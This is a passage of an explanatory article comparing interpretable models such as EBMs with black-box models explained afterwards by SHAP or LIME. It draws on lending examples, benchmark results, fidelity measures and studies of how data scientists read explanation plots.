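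The EBM did less well at predicting quantities. Across 35 such tasks, LightGBM's average rank among three models was 1.49 and the EBM's was 2.71. The paper's error ratios imply that the EBM's error was about 22% higher than LightGBM's, as a geometric mean over the tasks. The gap was under 5% for house prices, so it must have been much larger on some other tasks.

Those tasks probably include ones where several features act together. If a missed payment mattered only for low-income applicants under 25, an EBM limited to pairs of features could only approximate the effect. In a test on artificial data, Cheon and colleagues made the outcome the product of five features, and the EBM did no better than predicting the average every time. On real data, their own model, which allows larger interactions, had some of its biggest gains over the EBM on datasets from a ship's propulsion plant and from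 video transcoding. Data from machines like these is probably much less noisy than data about borrowers, so the pattern fits the theory.

Interactions among three or more features were unusual. When Cheon and colleagues split their fitted models into parts, single features and pairs accounted for a median of 99.2% of the variation in predictions over the 35 tasks. Dropping everything else still raised the error by a median of 4.1%.

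Medical screening is closer to the cases Rudin has in mind. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested models on 88,413 survey respondents. With one set of features, the EBM scored 0.8430, the same as XGBoost, while CatBoost, another boosting program, scored 0.8439. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences under 0.005 as unimportant. The EBM's predictions also correlated at about 0.99 with those of the tree-based models, so the models mostly agreed about each person. The study attributes the accuracy reported in this field to target leakage, meaning features that give away the answer, rather than to the type of model.

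The choice among readable models can affect accuracy more than the choice between an EBM and boosting. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested only interpretable methods, on 216 datasets. For predicting quantities, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best. Decision trees did worse, and linear models came last. For yes/no outcomes, EBMs had only a slight lead, and the other methods performed similarly, except naive Bayes, which did badly. A lender might therefore lose little accuracy by using logistic regression to predict default, but more by using a linear model to predict how much money it will recover. Methods that search for the smallest possible model took much longer to train.

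### Pretrained tabular models

Pretrained tabular models, such as TabPFN and TabICL, have joined boosting as strong competitors. A pretrained tabular model is a neural network that has learned from many other tables before it sees the lender's data. The lender gives it the past loans together with a new application, and it predicts the outcome without a separate round of training. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes the design of these models as "fundamentally opaque".

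In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared 16 models, including the EBM, boosting programs and three pretrained models. They tried up to 200 extra settings for each tunable model and combined the best settings into ensembles. TabPFNv2 could handle at most 10,000 training rows, but it beat the other models by a large margin on the 33 datasets within its limits. The researchers disclose that several of them had worked on TabPFNv2 or other models in the test.

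The TabArena leaderboard uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. A model rated 400 points above another should beat it about 91% of the time. The ratings don't measure the margin, so a model could earn that lead by winning by a thousandth each time. They are therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a lender would lose by choosing the EBM.

TabArena is more useful as a check on other benchmarks. Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets by hand and kept 51. They rejected others for reasons such as duplication, small size, poor quality or not being a real prediction task. Only 8 of the 35 datasets that Cheon and colleagues used for predicting quantities would meet these criteria, as would only 9 of the 72 in the collection that supplied the yes/no tasks. The averages in those comparisons therefore depend heavily on data that may not resemble a bank's.

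TabPFNv2 has a large lead on small datasets, which suggests that a lender with only a few thousand past loans might now lose some accuracy by choosing either boosting or an EBM. The ratings don't measure how much accuracy the lender would lose.

In the cardiovascular study, TabICL beat the EBM by only 0.001, but it took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor to score the 88,413 people, while the EBM took a tenth of a second. Running costs differ a lot between pretrained models. In a benchmark by the industry research site AIMultiple, processor time for the same work cost about $27 with TabFM and $0.68 with TabPFN-3.5. The size limits are becoming less of an obstacle, as *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports results on all 51 TabArena datasets, with up to 100,000 rows.

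Miftachov and colleagues have also tried to make these models easier to inspect. Their version predicts with a weighted average of past outcomes, so a loan officer could see which earlier borrowers counted most. On 55 datasets it performed about as well as existing pretrained models. However, they replaced only the network's last layer. The earlier layers, which determine which borrowers count as similar, are still a black box, so the officer couldn't see why the model compared the applicant with those borrowers.

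### A test with people who might use the models

All of these studies assume that some kinds of model are easier to understand than others. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), tested both this assumption and the models' accuracy, using two public datasets. In one task, a school has to find students likely to fail, using 1,044 records from Portugal. In the other, tax assessors have to find expensive houses among 21,613 sales near Seattle. In both tasks, staff can handle only a quarter of the cases.

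This limit makes precision important, meaning the share of the cases the model ranks in the top quarter that really are failing students or expensive houses. Bell and colleagues tuned all the models over a large grid of settings, with these results:

| Model | Students: accuracy | Students: precision | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (black box) | 89% | 77% | 89% | 85% |
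| Random forest (black box) | 87% | 70% | 89% | 78% |
| Logistic regression | 88% | 77% | 88% | 75% |
| Linear regression | 87% | 70% | 87% | 74% |
| Decision tree | 82% | 58% | 86% | 78% |
| Baseline | 77% | 20% | 75% | 20% |

On both datasets, the best black box and the best readable model were within about a percentage point of each other in accuracy. Comparing only accuracy would miss a larger gap in precision for houses, where XGBoost reached 85% and the decision tree 78%. If assessors visited a quarter of the houses, about 5,400, they would waste nearly 380 more visits using the tree. The study didn't include an EBM, which might have closed part of the gap.

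Bell and colleagues then recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. Each person saw one black box and one readable model, each with a list of its most important features. Some also saw SHAP charts for the black box. All participants had to predict the model's answer for one student or house and name the model's most important feature.

People did about equally well with black boxes and readable models on both tasks, but found the readable models more confusing. Those who saw a decision tree were the worst at identifying the most important feature, and often chose the one at the top of the tree. Bell and colleagues conclude that a black box may be both the most accurate and the most explainable model for its users.

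The results don't fully support this conclusion. The black box in the user study was the random forest, not XGBoost. It was no more precise than the best readable model participants saw, which was linear regression on the student data and the decision tree on the housing data. Guessing a yes/no answer is also easier than finding a fault, as a loan officer might have to do. Participants spent about ten minutes on the survey, and Bell and colleagues acknowledge that some misread the question about the most important feature. Still, the study is good evidence that people don't always understand a model just because it belongs to a readable class.

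### When one percentage point matters

Suppose a lender makes 100,000 decisions a year. If an interpretable model gets 12% of them wrong and a black box gets 11% wrong, the interpretable model makes 1,000 more mistakes a year, which affects too many people to ignore.

The readable model may still end up more accurate if its form helps people find mistakes. Suppose the data scientist notices that its curve for income makes no sense for self-employed applicants, because the lender recorded their income before expenses. If they make up 5% of the 100,000 applicants and the fault adds 20 percentage points to their error rate, fixing it prevents 5,000 × 0.20 = 1,000 errors. This would cancel the black box's advantage, provided the same fault goes unnoticed there.

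The readable model has no advantage if a SHAP chart would have revealed the fault just as quickly. If nobody finds the fault in either model, choosing the readable one leaves the lender with 1,000 extra errors. The lender can estimate the accuracy gap before launch, but it can't know how many faults it will find later. Held-out data may not reveal them, since it can contain the same misleading patterns, as in the newsgroup and pneumonia examples.

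The measured gap may also be due to chance. With 1,000 test cases and an error rate of 11%, the standard error is about one percentage point. With 88,413 cases, as in the cardiovascular study, it is about a tenth of a point. Comparing both models on the same cases reduces this uncertainty, but many lenders still couldn't tell whether a one-point gap on a small test set was real.

Refusing someone who would have repaid costs a lender a different amount from lending to someone who defaults. To find out how many decisions would change between two models, the lender has to apply its own cut-off to both and count the decisions that differ, because a gap of 0.01 in AUC doesn't mean that 1% of decisions change.

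### Data and models the benchmarks leave out

These results apply to tabular data, where each column usually means something to a person. Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks currently do better on raw data such as images. They also point to image networks with interpretable designs that matched the accuracy of black boxes, but those are much more complicated than a scorecard. An EBM can't be expected to work on the pixels of a scan or the raw samples of a sound recording. A hospital could first turn a scan into a few measurements, but the software that does this would often be a black box itself.

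The benchmarks also contain few tables with very many columns. For their yes/no tasks, Cheon and colleagues left out three datasets with between 500 and 1,776 features. A GAM with 1,000 features might predict well, but even without interactions between pairs of features, it could have 1,000 curves, more than anyone would read.

This problem can arise with far fewer features. The widest yes/no dataset that Cheon and colleagues used had 118. With InterpretML's default number of pair terms, an EBM trained on it could have 472 charts, and its benchmark score would depend on all of them. Billa and colleagues limited their decision trees to a depth of six to keep them readable, but a tree that deep can still have 64 leaves.

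Removing terms from a model can make it much less accurate. For house prices, Cheon and colleagues' own model had an error of $100,200. Keeping only its single-feature curves and pairs raised the error to $104,100, and keeping only the curves raised it to $125,100. They didn't refit the model after each cut, and refitting would probably have recovered some of the lost accuracy. A lender that plans to show its auditors 20 curves should therefore refit and test the model with only those 20 curves, because the published score for a full EBM doesn't apply to the smaller model.

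## Whether an explanation made afterwards matches the model

A lender that keeps its best-scoring black-box model gives up no accuracy, but it has to rely on a separate method to explain the model's predictions, and that explanation can be wrong. Suppose, for example, that the model predicts a 45% risk of default for applicants with a missed payment and 5% for everyone else. Half of the applicants have a missed payment. The data also records income, which the model ignores, but 90% of applicants with a missed payment have a low income, compared with 10% of the others.

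### Rudin's argument

Rudin's main point is that explanations "must be wrong." If an explanation matched the black box in every case, it would be a readable model that predicts equally well, and the lender could use it instead of the black box. So any explanation that the lender needs alongside the black box must differ from it in some cases. If the explanation is wrong for 10% of cases, a loan officer who doesn't know which ones can't trust it for the applicant in front of her. Rudin concludes that the officer can't trust the black box either.

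A data scientist who could see only the lender's predictions might explain them with a single rule, that the model gives a high risk to people with low incomes. This rule agrees with the black box for 90% of applicants. The other 10% are less of a problem than they seem, because the data scientist can check any applicant by running both the rule and the black box. But the two can agree even when the rule gives the wrong reason. For example, both give a high risk to an applicant with a low income and a missed payment, even though the black box didn't use income.

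Rudin considers this the more important misconception. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model using only those two could produce the same pattern. She would call such accounts "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

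She also objects that explanations leave out too much. For one photo of a dog, the heat map of the pixels that mattered for the label "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the one for "transverse flute". And if the black box has a fault, the data scientist has two models to troubleshoot.

### The replies

Rudin's main argument is strongest against a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box, like the rule about income. It applies less well to SHAP, because a SHAP value isn't a prediction. If the software calculates the value exactly, the statement "the missed payment accounts for 20 points of the gap between this applicant and the average" is true, but nobody could use it to replace the model. Her complaint about missing detail still applies, because two quite different models can give the same applicant identical SHAP values, as in the earlier loan example.

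Several philosophers defend even explanations that are partly false. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that scientists routinely distort their theories on purpose, and that science has not historically required strict fidelity to the truth. Physicists, for example, learn a lot by imagining surfaces without friction. The task is then to separate useful simplifications from deceptive ones. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, accepts approximate explanations for scientific work if researchers acknowledge the limits and test the resulting claims against evidence. A biologist who gets a misleading hint from a model can test it with an experiment, but a refused applicant usually has no way to test the explanation they receive.

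In *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) reply to Rudin that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgments either, and people rely on them anyway. They cite an experiment in which explanations helped users predict how a model's output would change with its input, and another in which radiologists found lung lesions more accurately with heat maps. They also cite studies in which explanations increased over-reliance or made teams perform worse. The favourable results show that an unfaithful explanation can be useful on average, but not that it gives the right reason for a particular patient, which is what Rudin was asking for.

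Another reply is that fidelity comes in degrees and can be measured. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that an all-or-nothing standard is probably unrealistic and that researchers should adopt a graded one. This is reasonable, but a good average score, like the 90% rule, doesn't show whether the explanation of one applicant's decision is accurate.

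Finally, sometimes there is no readable alternative. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, accept this for large language models. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) adds the case of older systems that an organisation can't rebuild or inspect, where only a post-hoc explanation is possible. Of the replies, this is the weakest for a lender that has a table of past loans and is free to train a new model.

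All of them assume that whoever produces the explanation is honest, but people can make attributions misleading on purpose. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt et al., 2022) concludes that explanations made afterwards are too ambiguous to meet the law's transparency aims when the provider and the recipient have opposed interests.

### Why there is more than one SHAP value

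Even an honest data scientist with perfect software has to choose between versions of SHAP. For the applicant with a low income and a missed payment, the black box predicts 45% and the average prediction is 25%, so SHAP has to divide 20 percentage points among the features. This requires estimating what the model would predict if only the applicant's low income were known, and there are two standard ways to calculate this.

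Interventional SHAP keeps the low income fixed and fills in the missed-payment value from all applicants at random. Half of all applicants have missed a payment, so the average prediction is 25%. Conditional SHAP fills in the value only from applicants who also have low incomes. Nine in ten of them have missed a payment, so the average prediction is 0.9 × 45% + 0.1 × 5% = 41%.

| | Interventional | Conditional |
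|---|---|---|
| Prediction with nothing known | 25% | 25% |
| Only low income known | 25% | 41% |
| Only missed payment known | 45% | 45% |
| Both known | 45% | 45% |
| SHAP value of low income | (0 + 0) / 2 = 0 points | (16 + 0) / 2 = 8 points |
| SHAP value of missed payment | (20 + 20) / 2 = 20 points | (4 + 20) / 2 = 12 points |

Both columns follow the Shapley formula, and both add up to 20. The uniqueness proof doesn't specify how to fill in the unknown features, just as it doesn't specify which background rows to use. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) makes this point about the whole family of methods, and Sarpong and Commey count at least four versions in it.

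The interventional values describe how the prediction changes when someone changes one input and leaves the rest alone. If the lender corrected a mistake in this applicant's income, the prediction would stay at 45%, so low income gets zero credit. The conditional values describe what a person learns about the prediction from knowing a feature. A colleague who hears only that an applicant has a low income should raise her guess of the model's prediction from 25% to 41%, so low income gets some credit.

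*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), which SHAP's two inventors co-wrote, argues that the right version depends on the application. But according to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional version for almost all uses, because the conditional one mistakes association for causation. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) also calls the conditional result misleading in a nearly identical two-feature example.

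Aas and colleagues prefer the conditional version for risk management because the interventional one tests the model on combinations that never occur. In the loan example, half of the low-income applicants it makes up have no missed payment, compared with only a tenth of real ones. This does no harm here because the model ignores income. But a real boosting model would have had few such applicants to learn from, and SHAP would include its predictions for them in the average, however unreliable they were.

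If fidelity means matching what the model does, the interventional values are the faithful ones in this example. The conditional values are still useful for checking whether poorer applicants get worse predictions, which they do here even though the model never uses income. Readers can't tell which version a chart shows if it is labeled only "SHAP".

### What attribution methods cannot guarantee

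People often read an attribution as a guide to what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this reading can be as unreliable as guessing. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

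When a model has only one feature, the SHAP value is the prediction minus the average prediction, so it doesn't measure how the prediction would change if the feature changed slightly. Suppose a model uses only the size of the loan and predicts a 30% risk for an applicant. If the average prediction is also 30%, the SHAP value is zero, even if the risk rises so steeply around this amount that borrowing slightly less would get the loan approved. With an average of 10%, the SHAP value is 20 percentage points, even if borrowing slightly less wouldn't change the prediction.

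Bilodeau and colleagues show that this holds generally. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution value, some model has both, because its predictions for very different applicants can bring the attribution to that value. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore can't tell whether the model's output near the applicant rises or falls with the feature. The true-positive and true-negative rates that a user can be sure of add up to at most 100%, which a coin flip also achieves.

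The theorem applies only if the feature takes more than a few distinct values, the background data includes some outside the applicant's neighbourhood, and the type of model is flexible enough. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models aren't, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly. Boosted trees predict in steps, so the theorem as written doesn't quite cover them, though the loan-size example works just as well with steps. Because the theorem is a worst-case result, it rules out a guarantee for SHAP but doesn't show how often SHAP misleads people about the models they actually build.

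Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tabular. For 20 test cases per dataset, they used the attributions to guess whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. They then compared these guesses with how the outputs changed when each feature moved by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of the experiments. Simpler methods that use only inputs close to the test case, including LIME, did much better on some tabular tasks but failed on others, and nothing indicated in advance when they would work. The tests didn't include boosted trees, the models that lenders are most likely to explain with SHAP.

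Bilodeau and colleagues suggest skipping the attribution and querying the model directly. To find out whether a smaller loan would help, the data scientist can change the amount and run the model again, perhaps at twenty different values. Questions about several features at once take more predictions. For ten features and a model whose output changes only gradually, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 predictions would detect more than 90% of real effects with no false alarms. A boosting model can usually make that many predictions in seconds.

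### When two methods disagree

Many data scientists run more than one explanation tool and get conflicting answers. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms, all of whom used tools such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

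Nearly all of them thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable. What they counted as disagreement was a different set of top features, a different order, or a different sign. One gave the example of a loan refusal where one explanation showed bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it counting against it. Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. Suppose SHAP and LIME explain the same refusal like this, where a plus sign means that the feature raised the predicted risk:

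| Rank | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed payment (+) | Missed payment (+) |
| 2 | Low income (+) | Short time in job (−) |
| 3 | Short time in job (+) | Low income (+) |

Feature agreement is the share of top features that appear in both lists, which is three out of three in this example. Sign agreement also requires the same sign, which gives two out of three. Rank agreement requires the same position instead, and only the missed payment has that, which gives one out of three. Signed rank agreement requires the same sign and position, which also gives one out of three. The other two measures cover any features the user cares about. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order (two out of three), and rank correlation is the usual statistical measure (0.5). Agreement between the same two explanations can range from one third to complete, depending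 on the measure.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on data about 4,937 criminal defendants and 1,000 German loan applicants, and on news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for several people. The methods disagreed more on the German data, perhaps because it has 20 features instead of seven. On photographs, LIME and SHAP shared 95% of their top features, while on news articles most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1.

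Four of the six methods use gradients, which tree models don't have, so some of the worst conflicts can't arise for a lender with a boosting model. Its data scientist would mainly be comparing LIME with SHAP, and these can conflict without either being wrong. In the loan-size example, a narrow LIME fit would report the steep slope near the applicant, while SHAP would report zero. The data scientist would be mistaken to treat these results as two answers to the same question.

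The researchers ran a separate online study of how people settle these conflicts, with 13 academics and 12 people from industry. Participants compared pairs of explanations for the defendant model and said which one they would rely on. They chose SHAP in two thirds of the cases where it was one of the conflicting methods. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and in another third they said one explanation matched intuition better. Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving them, and two proposed measuring fidelity. The samples are small, but choosing whichever explanation looks right is a bad habit anyway, because it hides the surprises an explanation is supposed to reveal.

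*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a model for agreement between explanation methods as well as for accuracy. People would then not have to choose between two conflicting charts. But agreement wouldn't establish that either chart is faithful to the model, since two methods can agree and both be misleading.

### When the same method gives different answers

A data scientist who uses only SHAP can still get conflicting explanations. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that refuses a loan with high confidence. One run of SHAP lists the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three features. A second run on the same model and applicant lists savings, the checking account and credit history.

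The runs differ because the general-purpose versions of SHAP use a random sample of background rows. Hwang and colleagues drew 100 rows, a common choice in SHAP's own tutorials, and repeated the draw with five random seeds. In the worst case they report in detail, a neural network trained on records of 45,000 borrowers, the top feature differed in 43% of comparisons between two runs. On two much smaller datasets, the usual top feature ranked first about 96% of the time. The average change in the SHAP values was tiny throughout, but when several features have nearly equal values, a small change is enough to reorder them. A data scientist who checks only the values could therefore easily conclude that the rankings are stable too.

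The software can also replace the random rows with a fixed summary of the data, made by grouping similar rows. The results then barely change between runs, but they can be further from explanations that use the full training data. Hwang and colleagues compared the two for a decision tree on the borrower data and found that the top three features differed substantially in 89% of comparisons when the software used the summary, against 6% when it used random rows.

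Explanations were generally less stable for predictions near 50%, but on the borrower data several models had less stable explanations for nearly certain predictions. The researchers couldn't fully control the other random steps in the software, so the background rows may not explain all of the variation. The fast method for trees avoids some of these steps, though its results still depend on the background rows.

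Retraining a model can also change its explanation. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no method can guarantee a ranking of features that is faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete. Suppose income and the ratio of debt to income carry almost the same information. One training run happens to rely mainly on income, and another, with a different random seed, relies mainly on the ratio. A faithful ranking puts income first for one model and the ratio first for the other, so it isn't stable. A stable ranking is either wrong about one of the models or ties the two features, which makes it incomplete. The proof assumes only a Rashomon set whose models rank the features differently, and the researchers checked it in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

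Boosting makes the problem worse because whichever feature the first tree picks tends to stay ranked higher. In theory, it gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other feature, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.8, the factor is 2.8. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend training five models to find which pairs of features are unstable, and averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 models when users need a stable ranking.

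The average over 25 models is useful for finding which features matter for predicting default in the data, but not for explaining a refusal to an applicant, because the lender used only one model. If that model relied on income, then income was the reason, even if that reliance was an accident of training. Hwang and colleagues generally found that on small datasets, retraining changed explanations more than resampling the background data did, and on large ones it changed them less.

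### Measuring fidelity

Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed 617 conference papers, 56% of which claimed to measure fidelity. But the measures conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) sorts eight of them into three groups. The first group compares the attributions with how the prediction changes when features are altered. The second removes the features that the explanation names and scores the explanation higher if the prediction changes a lot. The third keeps only those features, or alters all the others, and scores the explanation higher if the prediction changes little.

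These can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Consider a third loan model and an applicant with a missed payment, a low income and a large loan:

| What the applicant has | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| All three | 50% |
| Low income and a large loan, no missed payment | 45% |
| A missed payment, without both of the others | 20% |
| Low income only, a large loan only, or none | 5% |

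One explanation names the missed payment as the main reason, and another names low income. Removing the missed payment lowers the predicted risk by 5 points, while removing the low income lowers it by 30, so low income ranks higher on the removal test (called comprehensiveness). Keeping only the missed payment leaves a risk of 20%, while keeping only the low income leaves 5%, so the missed payment ranks higher on the retention test (called sufficiency). Neither test is faulty, because the first measures how much the prediction depends on a factor and the second measures how much of the predicted risk remains with that factor alone.

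Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be faithful is not enough until someone specifies what the explanation claims. The claim "the decision depended on this" is checked with the removal test, and "this would have been enough" with the retention test. This seems better than looking for the one correct measure, though it means more work for the data scientist, who has to write the claim down before testing it.

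The same problem affects measures that compare numbers. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) describes the Faithfulness Estimate, which alters features, records how much the prediction changes, and calculates the correlation between those changes and the attributions, from −1 to 1. For the black box that ignores income, altering income changes nothing and altering the missed payment changes the prediction by 40 points. Interventional SHAP (0 for income and 20 for the missed payment) and conditional SHAP (8 and 12) both give the missed payment the larger attribution. With only two features, that is enough for both to get a perfect correlation.

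Explanation infidelity is a stricter measure that compares the size of the attributions with how much the model's output changes when the inputs change. Conditional SHAP scores poorly on it because it gives 8 points to income. Interventional SHAP also scores poorly, because it gives the missed payment 20 points, but removing the missed payment lowers the risk by 40. Those 20 points are a share of the gap between the prediction and the average, so the poor score arises because infidelity measures a different quantity.

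Each of these tests also requires a decision about what "removing" a feature means. The data scientist could replace a loan amount with zero, the average, or another applicant's amount. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that in two popular tests, which delete or restore features one after another, this choice strongly affects how explanation methods rank. *XAI-Units* (2025) points out that fidelity scores usually give only a rough idea of how methods compare, because nobody knows the correct attributions for a real model. It proposes unit tests like those programmers write for ordinary software.

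### Checks a data scientist can run

Most of the useful checks take a few lines of code, and each one supports a fairly narrow conclusion.

| Check | What passing proves | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the SHAP values and compare the total with the prediction minus the average | The values account for the whole gap | The division between features; both versions of SHAP pass |
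| Run the tool on a small model whose workings are known | The tool and its settings give the right answer for that model | Its answers for a more complicated model |
| Compare a surrogate with the black box on held-out cases | The two usually give the same output | The surrogate may use different features |
| Remove the named features and predict again | The prediction depends on them, for that choice of replacement | Other features may matter as much |
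| Keep only the named features and predict again | They are nearly enough to produce the prediction | The prediction may not need them |
| Repeat the explanation with new seeds and background rows | The result isn't an accident of sampling | A stable result can be consistently misleading |
| Retrain the model several times and compare rankings | The ranking isn't an accident of one training run | Whether it is faithful to the model in use |
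| Change one feature over a range of values and predict again | What the model does for this applicant over that range | Changes to several features at once |

The last check is often the best one to start with because it needs no explanation method or theory of fidelity. For the applicant whose explanation was in doubt at the beginning, it takes two predictions. The black box still predicts 45% when the applicant's income is raised, but predicts 5% when the missed payment is removed.

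## How well data scientists read the explanations they produce

An explanation can match the model exactly and still mislead the data scientist who produced it. Suppose a lender replaces missing ages with the average, 38, but only in the records of people who repaid. A boosting model would learn that 38-year-olds are unusually safe borrowers, and a correct SHAP plot would show a spike at that age. The plot is useful only if the data scientist notices the spike, doubts it and checks the data. Kaur and colleagues tested whether data scientists do this.

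### Six problems in an income dataset

The researchers first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about what goes wrong in their daily work. They then built six common problems from the interviews into a study using 1994 US census data, in which a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000.

Eleven data scientists then each received a printed tutorial and a notebook with the data, a trained model and one explanation tool. Six had a GAM, and five had SHAP applied to a gradient-boosting model. The researchers asked a question about each problem and counted the problem as found if the participant expressed any confusion, suspicion or wish for more testing.

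| Problem | How it appeared in the study | Found by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age set to 38 for a tenth of the high earners, which caused a spike | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" listed separately | 1 |
| Redundant features | Education stored in two columns, which can split its importance | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours grouped into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 |
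| Old data | A question about using the 1994 model today | 10 |
| Too few cases | A request to improve the model using 20 wrong predictions | 8 |

Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, but they rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 and the reasonableness of the explanations at 5.0. The average overstates how useful the plots were, because most of the successes came from two problems that a data scientist can recognise from general experience. The other four were faults in the data itself, and participants found them in only 11 of 44 chances.

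Some participants saw a fault and explained it away. One GAM user noticed that age 38 had the strongest effect on income and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A SHAP user ran an extra check and reported, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" But that check used the same faulty data as the model, so it was bound to agree. The participant took evidence that the explanation was faithful to the model as evidence that the pattern was real.

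Several participants trusted the tools because they were public and popular. One didn't fully understand what SHAP values were but assumed there was a good reason the package showed them. Two others made little use of their tool because it explained things less clearly than they had expected.

### The survey with rearranged plots

To get a larger sample, Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Respondents saw the same data, models and tools, but only as images, which included the results of some common commands, so they couldn't explore for themselves. For 97 of them, the researchers had rearranged the feature names in the overall ranking and the single-prediction charts so that the least important features appeared most important.

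Respondents who saw the rearranged plots were less confident that the model was reasonable, and the GAM users among them were more sceptical than the SHAP users. However, respondents with rearranged plots rated the explanations about as reasonable as other respondents did, were no more likely to voice suspicions, and considered the model just as ready to deploy. One person with a rearranged SHAP plot wrote that a college education, a full-time job, marriage and white race all pointed to a high income, and that this made sense.

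Of the 197 respondents, 18.3% gave the model a low rating for readiness and 14.2% were neutral, so about two thirds thought it was ready. Most of the high ratings came from intuition based on earlier projects. A survey rating has no consequences, and people might be more careful with a model they were responsible for. Still, the respondents who gave low ratings tended to use the plots as intended, asking what was happening at ages 37 and 38 or why marital status was the top predictor.

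The survey also asked people to describe what the score axis on each kind of plot meant:

| Description of the score axis | Single prediction | One feature's curve | Overall ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Did not understand it | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

People in the last row often thought that the scores were the model's predictions or the outcomes in the data. A data scientist who made this mistake with the loan model would read a SHAP value of 12.5 points as a 12.5% risk of default. The figures may somewhat understate how many respondents understood the axis, since those who copied out its title may have been in a hurry. But even if all of them understood it, about half of the respondents would still have misunderstood it.

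#### How far the result favours GAMs

GAM users did better than SHAP users on four factual questions about the plots. They were also more confident that they understood the plots and reported less mental effort. These differences appeared with both the normal and the rearranged plots, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

Five of the six authors worked at Microsoft Research, which developed the explainable boosting machine, the GAM used in the test. The sixth began the work there as an intern. The six authors registered their analysis in advance, which limits how much they could have influenced the result. They also thank one of SHAP's inventors for feedback on the paper.

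A bigger problem for the comparison is that the two tools explained different models. Running SHAP on the GAM would have taken too much computing, so the SHAP users saw a LightGBM model. The models scored almost the same on test data (0.907 and 0.904), but they could have learned different patterns, and LightGBM can include interactions that make its plots messier. The survey therefore compared two combinations of tool and model, and the advantage of one over the other may not come from the design of the plots.

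The eleven people in the first part of the study also rated their familiarity with the data at only 2 out of 7 on average. A data scientist who had worked with the same columns for months would probably notice that they contained three names for federal employees, so the study may underestimate how many faults people find in their own projects.

### A similar test at a bank

For a master's thesis at TU Delft, *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, Baghele (2021) ran a similar test with ten data scientists at the Dutch bank ING. Half used SHAP and half used a GAM. The model used home-equity credit data, which is closer to their usual work, to predict whether an applicant would repay within two years.

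Nine of the ten noticed the spike caused by filled-in missing values, compared with four of eleven in the earlier study. They did no better on the other faults in the data. Two noticed the redundant features, one the duplicate categories and one the arbitrary ones. A spike stands out in a single plot, but finding a redundant feature requires comparing two plots and wondering why they look alike.

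One GAM user noticed the spike and called it interesting, but still gave the top rating for both understanding the explanation and finding it reasonable. Baghele found this pattern, which the thesis calls disuse, in five people's answers. Three people showed signs of misuse, meaning they took a plot at face value. Nobody gave a tool's popularity as a reason to trust it.

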